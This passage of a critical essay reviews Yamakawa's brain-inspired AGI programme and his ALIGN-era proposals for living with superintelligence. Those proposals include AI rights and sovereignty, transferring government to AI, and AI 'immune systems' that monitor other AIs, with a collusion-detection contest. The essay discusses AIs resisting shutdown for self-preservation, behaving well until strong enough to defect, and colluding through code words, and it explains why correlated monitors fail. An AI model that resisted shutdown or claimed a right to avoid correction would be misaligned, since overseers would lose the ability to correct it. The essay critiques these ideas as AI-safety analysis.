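A BRA lets programmers choose their learning methods, but if every team chooses differently, the modules may not be able to learn together. In *A Whole Brain Probabilistic Generative Model*, Taniguchi, Yamakawa and colleagues (2021) propose using one family of methods throughout. Tadahiro Taniguchi, then at Ritsumeikan University, is the first author, and the group also includes Kenji Doya, a neuroscientist at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology.

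A probabilistic generative model describes how hidden causes produce observations. If z is the kind of object in front of a robot and x is the camera image, then

p(x, z) = p(z) p(x | z)

Here p(z) is how common each kind of object is, and p(x | z) is how likely each kind is to produce a given image. When the robot sees an image, it uses these to infer p(z | x), the probability of each kind of object given that image. It learns by predicting its own observations, so nobody has to label them.

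Modules can cooperate by exchanging such probabilities. A vision module estimates what the object is and sends the estimate to a speech module, which revises it using the words the robot hears and sends it back. The vision module then updates its model of what such objects look like. The brain is full of loops, which these models do not allow. To get around this, the team sorts the brain's connections into those that generate predictions and those that infer causes, and routes some signals to the next moment in time.

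In earlier experiments that Taniguchi and colleagues describe, robots learned the names of places, and learned concepts of objects by interacting with people. But the prototype that combined the most functions followed Doya's simpler 1999 proposal instead of the BRA. In that proposal, the neocortex learns without labels, the basal ganglia learn from rewards and the cerebellum learns from corrected examples. In *From Whole-Brain Architecture to General-Purpose Intelligent Robots* (2025), Akira Taniguchi, a co-author of the 2021 paper, still listed connecting that prototype to BRA-driven development as the next step.

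Work on the hippocampus has gone further. Akira Taniguchi, Ayako Fukawa and Yamakawa designed a model of the hippocampus and its surroundings in 2022, and a larger team adapted it for a robot in 2024. They tested it on the kidnapped robot problem, in which someone moves a robot without warning and it has to work out where it is. The robot recovered quickly and located itself better than it did with conventional models. The brain-like layout may not fully explain the improvement, since the system also included a world model, a network that learns to predict what the robot will observe next.

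### How much of the brain is covered

When Yamakawa wrote the 2021 paper, an expert was reading articles and typing the findings into a spreadsheet. Ashihara, Horiguchi and Yamakawa argue in *A Roadmap for the Datafication of Comprehensive Anatomical Knowledge of the Brain* (2024) that the literature is too large and varied for this, and that covering the entire brain requires automatic extraction. The team uses large language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. According to KAKEN, the team had entered data from about 250 papers and was developing ways to check their credibility.

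The KAKEN report gives no accuracy figure for the software. Accuracy matters because SCID rejects designs that contradict the wiring, so one invented or missing connection could eliminate the right design. If the software got each connection right 95 percent of the time and its errors were independent, a region with 20 connections would be entirely correct only 36 percent of the time.

WBAI also asks other researchers to contribute data. Yamakawa (2024) announced in *1st International Whole Brain Architecture Workshop* that its first international workshop would include a tutorial on making BRA data. More than 100 people attended online that July, according to the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative's *2nd International Whole Brain Architecture Workshop* (2024). The second workshop followed in Tokyo and online in February 2025, and the third in November 2025 at ICONIP, a conference on neural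 networks. One data paper from the first meeting, listed in the University of Tokyo's *Publications*, covers only part of one area of the hippocampus and its neighbours.

WBAI gives an annual Incentive Award of 50,000 yen to researchers in the wider field. Recent winners include Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University, for reverse-engineering natural intelligence with embodied agents and whole-brain data, and Meysam Hashemi, for computer models of individual patients' brains (Yamakawa, 2026, *WBAI Incentive Award 2026*).

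The roadmap in the 2021 paper has four milestones: a BIF for almost the whole brain, HCDs for almost the whole brain, one integrated program that covers it, and finally a search for AGI by running and revising that program in a virtual world. By late 2025 the group had BRA data for the hippocampus and for the amygdala, which is important in fear, and had joined the two. It had also worked on the entorhinal cortex, signals within the neocortex and the analysis of speech. This work is substantial but falls well short of an integrated program. In *A Study on the Brain-Morphic Software Implementation and Testing System (BITS)*, Yamakawa, Tawatsuji and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the approach "struggles with building large-scale brain-inspired systems". Their remedy is a framework that guides developers from design to testing and lets them model each uniform circuit with either realistic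 spiking neurons or more abstract networks that need less computation.

### The bet against scale

Meanwhile, other developers had made rapid progress without a map of the brain. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a review of what neuroscience and AI can offer each other, reports that large language models can pass professional examinations, write working code and debug it. Industry spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, nearly all of it on one design, the transformer, trained on enormous datasets. Yamakawa had expected progress to require a search through countless combinations of modules, but one general design learned a great many tasks and kept improving with more computing power.

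Yamakawa's grant is tiny by comparison, so his slow progress does not prove that brain-like designs are worse. But working from a blueprint was supposed to save effort, so the difference in funding explains only part of the gap.

Neuroscience research also weakens the case that a brain-like design must start from anatomy. Japan's national brain programme aimed to build a "digital brain" by combining anatomical and physiological data into mathematical models. Its project leader, Shigeo Okabe of RIKEN, reported in 2026 that researchers can design models that usefully predict brain function without starting from such data. Okabe also noted that the inner workings of predictive models are increasingly hard to access, which supports Yamakawa's other argument for a brain-like design, that people would find it easier to understand.

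Yamakawa relies on that argument in his response to rival routes to AGI. In *超知能と人類の架け橋としてのヒト脳型AI* ("Human-brain-like AI as a bridge between superintelligence and humanity"), Yamakawa (2024) accepts that any project might build the first AGI. He wants a brain-like design ready by then so that developers can redesign the earliest AGIs to resemble it, and he plans to publish the design as early as possible. Because the program's calculations would correspond to activity in the brain, he expects people to be able to interpret them, including those related to pain and empathy. The brain-like system would then serve as an intermediary between people and superintelligence.

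This is a sensible retreat from the claim that copying the brain might be the fastest route to AGI, but remaking an AGI may amount to building another. Akira Taniguchi still asks how to map a language model onto the brain and whether it corresponds only to the language areas. A brain-like layout also does not guarantee that people can understand the result. An engineer may know that a module corresponds to the amygdala but be unable to tell from its millions of weights what it has learned.

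The strongest remaining argument for brain-inspired research concerns action in the physical world. In an abstract in CiNet's *11th CIC Abstracts* (2026), Doya writes that language models have superhuman knowledge and skills in words and code, but that behaving in the physical world is still a challenge. Yamakawa had called this physical side of intelligence "child" AI. His collaborators are not the only ones working on it, however. Other laboratories now train large models on robot data, and Akira Taniguchi wants to update the group's own modules with transformers.

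WBAI's target of about 2030 therefore looks more plausible as a forecast of when AGI will arrive than as a plan for building it. Some leaders in the field expect AGI within a few years, but to get there by its own route, WBAI would have about three years to finish the wiring data, work out what almost every brain region computes and build the integrated program.

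## ALIGN and the case for living with superintelligence, 2023 to 2026

From 2023 Yamakawa wrote increasingly about how people could survive a superintelligence they cannot control. He has done much of this work through the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a Japanese non-profit that promotes alignment research.

### The founding of ALIGN

In March 2023 the AI safety company Conjecture and Araya, a Japanese AI and neuroscience company, held the first Japan AI Alignment Conference. The organisers' *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem* counts 65 participants: 27 from Japan, 21 from the West and 17 online. Some participants started a Slack channel that soon had nearly 150 members, and Araya hired at least one researcher to work on alignment full-time. It is unclear whether Yamakawa attended.

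ALIGN was founded later that year, according to an abstract by its chair, Koichi Takahashi, on the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology's page *WCCI 2024 AIガバナンス公開フォーラム* (2024) ("WCCI 2024 open forum on AI governance"). His slides for the same talk, *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan* (2024), date the founding to September 2024, which must be a mistake because he gave the talk that June. The slides list Ryota Kanai, Araya's chief executive, as co-founder, and Yamakawa as a director alongside Ippei Fujisawa of Araya and Yusuke Hayashi. Hayashi had studied quantum entanglement around black holes and then worked at the Bank of Japan, according to CCBT's *Hayashi Yusuke*. ALIGN is a general incorporated association, a common legal form for Japanese non-profits.

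By mid-2024 ALIGN had about 100 active members on Slack. It ran webinars and study groups, held a contest for scenarios of a future with superintelligence, and was about to launch what Takahashi called the first introductory course on alignment in Japanese. Over the next year and a half, it aimed to make alignment a normal part of public discussion, research and policy in Japan.

Takahashi defines alignment broadly. In the narrow sense, alignment means making one AI model behave as its developers and users want. The broad sense also covers societies of people, AIs and eventually AGIs, where systems that behave well individually may still interact badly. In Takahashi's classification, Yamakawa's work belongs to the most distant part of the field, societies that include AGI.

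### Japan's reticence about existential risk

Takahashi founded ALIGN with others because Japan paid little attention to long-term risks from AI. Japan led the Hiroshima AI Process, a 2023 agreement among the G7 countries, and opened the world's third AI safety institute in 2024, but its discussions of AI mostly concerned present problems such as bias, copyright and false information.

Culture may be part of the reason. *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* (Yamakawa, 2025), which calls for humans and AIs to live together, describes a Japanese tradition of welcoming robots and other non-human beings as companions. Yamakawa presents the tradition as a strength, but people who expect AI to be a companion may be slow to worry about its dangers.

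The organisers of the 2023 conference suspected as much. They found Japan more optimistic about technology than the West, and thought ideas from Buddhism and Shinto led people to expect a superintelligence to be conscious and benevolent. Some participants had trouble with the language and concepts of alignment. Yet the organisers had to turn people away, and most respondents to a survey afterwards expressed urgency and concern. People who sign up for an alignment conference are not typical, but if two days of talks could have this effect, unfamiliarity probably explains part of the reticence.

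Hayashi gives a different explanation in slides from June 2025, arguing that only governments and companies trying to build AGI take alignment seriously, and that Japan lacks the power to build it. Canada is evidence against this, because Takahashi's slides list it with the United States and Britain as a place where AI safety organisations are multiplying, although none of the leading AGI developers is based there. Canada does share a language with most of the field, and language was one of the obstacles at the 2023 conference.

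### From lost control to mutual alignment

Yamakawa made his briefest case for living with superintelligence in 2024, in the one-page Niigata symposium paper where he also proposed brain-like AI as an intermediary. He begins by forecasting that various autonomous AGIs and superintelligences will appear in the near future, and that people may be unable to keep them under control. He does not defend this forecast in the paper, but in later work he relies on Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, who argues that nobody can fully explain, predict or control a sufficiently advanced AI, even in principle.

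The next premise is that a superintelligence may act to preserve itself. The usual argument for this is instrumental convergence. A system is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it keeps running, so it may resist being switched off even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

Yamakawa adds that such an AI may "feel" pain or discomfort. The quotation marks are his, and he means a cognitive reaction to circumstances. He thinks that if such AIs appear, people who oppose discrimination should consistently recognise them as a new kind of being with sovereignty and dignity.

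I find this the weakest step. A program can detect damage and avoid it without experiencing anything, and someone can consistently oppose discrimination while giving moral standing only to beings that have experiences. Yamakawa would need to show either that these reactions amount to suffering or that moral standing does not require suffering.

His last premise is that current alignment research is limited because it treats superintelligence as a mere tool. He concludes that people should recognise superintelligences as rights holders and consider "mutual alignment", in which each side adjusts to the other and respects its sovereignty and dignity.

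The conclusion could hold without the premise about pain. If people can't control a superintelligence, they need it to be well disposed towards them whether or not it is conscious, and treating it with respect may be prudent. But this argument assumes that the superintelligence cares about respect, which does not follow from its wanting to survive.

Yamakawa suggests five roles for human-brain-like AGI in the relationship between people and superintelligence. Other superintelligences could use it as a simulator to learn how people think, and it could explain their reasoning and debates to people. It could carry on human culture, and it could argue among superintelligences for the survival and welfare of existing humans. It could also succeed humanity, as a descendant that people should help to flourish. The last two roles may conflict, because a successor has less reason to argue for its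 predecessors. People would also depend on explanations they could not check.

### From a research field to a manifesto

Yamakawa had gone further than mutual alignment in 2023, when *Life revolution scenario*, written with Matsuo, proposed handing control of powerful technology to a society of digital life forms so that life could last. *Sustainability of Digital Life Form Societies* (Yamakawa, 2024) continues the reasoning. It argues that life on Earth multiplies exponentially, which makes lasting peace difficult, whereas a digital society could start up individuals only when it needs them. However, software is much easier to copy than an animal. A digital society would stay small only if something stopped its members from multiplying, and that takes the kind of enforcement that human societies find hard.

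Yamakawa next called for a research field on how people could adapt, survive and keep as many of their current values as possible in a world dominated by a superintelligence (*Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches*, June 2024). Written for the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, *Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research* (Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto, 2024) developed the idea and included the well-being of AIs among its aims. The field's first workshop took place in March 2025 at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

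One part of the field would study superintelligence itself, including how valuable humans are to it and when it would stop needing them. Yamakawa gives the example of AlphaGo, a Go program that began by learning from records of human games. The example is discouraging because AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, became stronger without using any.

Another part would look for ways to influence a superintelligence. The ideas include a worldwide switch to disable electronics with electromagnetic pulses, and bluffing about how many kill switches people have. Yamakawa warns that such means could destroy trust between people and the superintelligence. The remaining part concerns what people would live for without work, how to spread power among many institutions, and whether to settle in space.

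In early 2025, Yamakawa proposed an alliance between humans and AI called the Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement (NAIA). *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"* (Yamakawa, 2025) introduces the "Benevolent Convergence Hypothesis" that advanced AI may, under certain conditions, develop benevolent values.

Yamakawa turned the idea into a public campaign with the Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto, which he launched under his own name on 13 June 2025 at Interop Tokyo, a technology trade show. The manifesto is a single sentence describing the most promising future as one in which humans, AIs and other intelligences "live in symbiosis and flourish together, protecting each other's well-being". The early signatories he lists include Yampolskiy, the neural network theorist Shunichi Amari, Tadahiro Taniguchi and the science fiction writer Satoshi Hase.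 The vision resembles EcSIA, his 2015 ecosystem of people and AIs, but he no longer assumes that people would control its direction.

The detailed plans contain little equality. The announcement includes a proposal to suppress human conflicts that harm the most advanced AIs, at least in the short term. According to the AI Alignment Network's *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, Yamakawa proposed a treaty between humans and AIs at a public discussion in Tokyo on 15 July 2025, and suggested that trusted groups of people help lead a transition from human government to joint government and then to government by AI. Friendly AIs would also manage technologies that could cause catastrophes, such as nuclear weapons. This would address his old worry about the growing number of people able to destroy the world, but it would give the weapons to AIs that people cannot control.

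The discussion was meant for people who hesitated to sign. Panellists thought that some of them expected AI to overtake humans too fast for symbiosis, and that employees of AI companies could not contradict their employers' description of AI as a tool. Hitoshi Matsubara, an AI researcher known for work on shogi, answered that a tool can also be a partner. Professional shogi players now train with programs far stronger than they are, and the game has since gained attention. But shogi programs have no goals of their own, so they are a poor guide to a superintelligence that has them.

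On 1 January 2026 ALIGN set up an Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter to organise these activities. Yamakawa signed *Greetings on the Establishment of "Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter"* (2026) as the chapter's chair. Its council includes AI researchers, neuroscientists, a legal philosopher and a phenomenologist. ALIGN credits Yamakawa and the data science company Bitgrit as the chapter's founding supporters.

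### Emergent machine ethics

Symbiosis depends on AIs having suitable values. Yamakawa, Rzepka and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Machine Ethics*, doubt that people can supply these values and keep them in place. They argue that human supervisors cannot keep up with improving AI, that fixed values go out of date as people change, and that controlling each AI does not control what many AIs do together. As an alternative, they propose "co-creative ethics", norms that humans and AIs form by interacting.

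The programme has three parts. The first uses game theory and simulations of many learning agents to find the conditions under which such norms emerge. The second is a system in which AIs and people judge one another's conduct and AIs could refuse to help build weapons or malware. In the third, people use existing alignment methods, such as learning from human behaviour, to give early AIs a good start. Unlike ordinary alignment, this would leave the AIs' later development free.

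The game theory rests on the evolutionarily stable strategy, one that a small number of deviants cannot displace. Let E(A, B) be the payoff to a player of strategy A who meets a player of strategy B. S is stable if, for every rival strategy T, either

E(S, S) > E(T, S)

or the two are equal and E(S, T) > E(T, T). The following payoffs, invented as an illustration, show why the starting point matters:

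| Own strategy | Partner cooperates | Partner exploits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 4 | 0 |
| Exploit | 3 | 2 |

Cooperation is stable when everyone cooperates, because a lone exploiter gets 3 while the others get 4. Exploitation is also stable, since a lone cooperator among exploiters gets 0 while the others get 2. If x is the share of cooperators, a cooperator gets 4x on average and an exploiter gets 3x + 2(1 − x), so cooperation spreads only if more than two thirds of the population already cooperates.

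Yamakawa and colleagues accept that good norms may not emerge, and call their emergence a hope. Their programme is still theoretical, so nobody has shown how to move a real society of AIs past such a threshold.

Even if cooperation wins, it may not protect humans, because the payoffs above come from AIs dealing with other AIs. If humans become too weak to affect those payoffs, a norm of cooperating with AIs and ignoring people would succeed just as well as one that protects everybody. The programme has to show that AIs would also cooperate with people, and studying cooperation among equals will not settle that.

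Yamakawa also helped organise a machine ethics workshop at the AAAI conference in Singapore on 26 January 2026. The workshop accepted 11 of 23 submissions. In the *Preface for The Machine Ethics Workshop*, Yamakawa, Slavkovik and colleagues call for combining emergent ethics with formal verification, the mathematical checking of a system's behaviour. This position is more moderate than that of the 2025 paper, which contrasts control with symbiosis and calls continued control of superintelligence "infeasible".

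### AI immune systems

Norms need enforcement, and Yamakawa (2026) proposes in *Does an AI Society Need an Immune System?* that AIs should enforce them. In an AI immune system, many AI agents would watch one another's behaviour, report anything unusual, and together slow down, isolate or shut down an agent that several of them had flagged.

Yamakawa accepts Yampolskiy's case that perfect monitoring is impossible, but points out that about a third of the arguments concern human limits, such as slow reactions, which don't apply if the monitor is an AI. Other arguments still apply, because no monitor can detect an ability before it appears, and an AI may behave well until it is strong enough to defect. Yamakawa argues that AI monitors could at least respond much faster once something happens, and that an imperfect immune system is far better than none.

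Yamakawa notes that his case for many monitors depends on their independence. Suppose that each of ten monitors catches half of all dangerous actions and wrongly flags one harmless action in 100. If their errors are independent and the network acts on three alarms, it catches 95 percent of dangerous actions and wrongly stops only about one harmless action in 9,000. If the ten are copies of one model, they make the same errors, and the network is no better than a single monitor.

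Real AI models often share training data and methods, so their errors are likely to overlap. Communication may make this worse, because monitors that confer before raising an alarm could lose the differences that made them useful. At a second public discussion in July 2025, Hayashi described simulations in which language models with opposing opinions tended to neutralise each other's views when they talked, according to the AI Alignment Network's *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*.

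The AI Alignment Network's *AI Immune System (AIS)* describes four layers, from local sensors to a global network, that are meant to detect and stop dangerous behaviour within 15 to 30 seconds. The plan is for people to make the decisions in 2026 and 2027 and for the system to run almost on its own by 2032 to 2035, when it would also watch for catastrophic actions by humans. The first practical test is a contest to find collusion in conversations between AI agents that assess insurance claims. It starts with open agreements to inflate a claim and moves on to code words.

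Someone also has to decide what counts as deviant. Yamakawa said in the July discussion that disputes about facts should settle as evidence accumulates, while disputes about values need rules that let different value systems coexist. In the 2026 essay he concedes that it is an open question whose interests the immune system would serve. Unlike a biological immune system, which protects one body, it could protect a society of AIs from the people in it.

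### Reasons to keep the bargain

When someone at the first discussion asked what humans could offer AIs, Yamakawa said AIs could learn from the robustness and redundancy that living societies have developed over a long time. This gives a superintelligence a reason to study people, but it could learn much of that from records or from a small number of people kept for the purpose.

A better reason is that AIs depend on power stations, chip factories and repairs, and people still do most of the work these require. Yamakawa (2024) used large language models to rate how hard it would be for AI systems to acquire the technologies they need to sustain themselves. He estimated that full independence could take more than a century with current technology, but much less with human help.

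The estimate is only as reliable as the language models' general knowledge, and a superintelligence would not stay at current levels of technology. Even if the figure is right, people have bargaining power only while AI needs them, and each robot factory they build shortens that time. A superintelligence could sensibly cooperate until it became independent and then stop cooperating.

Yamakawa and colleagues suggest that people's treatment of today's AI may shape a later superintelligence's view of humanity. This is possible, since models learn from text about how people treat AI, but this influence would have to last through many rounds of redesign by AIs themselves. Hayashi's own work is a reason for doubt. Hayashi and Takahashi proved in 2025 that a theoretically ideal intelligent agent maximises its "empowerment", roughly its range of available actions. Hayashi infers that such an agent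 would depart from human instructions, and that intelligence alone therefore does not guarantee cooperation.

One reader of the manifesto's announcement on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, objected that equal coexistence with a superintelligence would first require a solution to alignment or control. Another reader, not Yamakawa, replied that the manifesto supports more work on both and is also an attempt to find ways to preserve something if they fail. I think this defence supports symbiosis as a fallback but not as a substitute for alignment, because a superintelligence that keeps its promises to weaker beings is already aligned in an important respect.

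### Control and moral standing

Yamakawa presented the 2024 research field as such a fallback. He wrote that the research might go unused if superintelligence took more than 100 years to arrive, if humanity halted its development, or if someone found a revolutionary way to control it. Planning of this kind need not weaken efforts to control superintelligence.

The later plans are harder to defend in this way, because under them people would give up control deliberately. If people hand decisions to AI by 2035 because they expect to lose control anyway, they help make the forecast come true. It would be safer to make each transfer reversible and conditional on evidence that the AIs can be trusted. The chapter's plan includes establishing trust before each new phase, but people will find it harder to judge the evidence as the AIs surpass them.

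Recognising the moral standing of AIs could also make them harder to control. A model that has learned in training that its welfare matters may resist being changed or switched off. This worry applies more strongly to Yamakawa's proposal, because he goes beyond concern for welfare and proposes rights and sovereignty.

If, as Yamakawa assumes, almost any goal gives an AI a reason to preserve itself, it will resist being switched off whether or not people tell it that it matters, and withholding recognition achieves little. But training an AI on such messages could still strengthen the tendency or give it arguments that persuade people not to intervene. Researchers could test which effect is larger by training otherwise identical models with and without the messages and comparing how they respond to shutdown.

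Legal rights could also limit control well before any AI could resist by force. If an AI had a right to continued existence, its developer might need a court's permission to delete it. Yamakawa's AI immune system would shut down a suspect agent within 30 seconds, which leaves no time for a hearing. He would have to decide which AIs hold rights and when safety overrides those rights.
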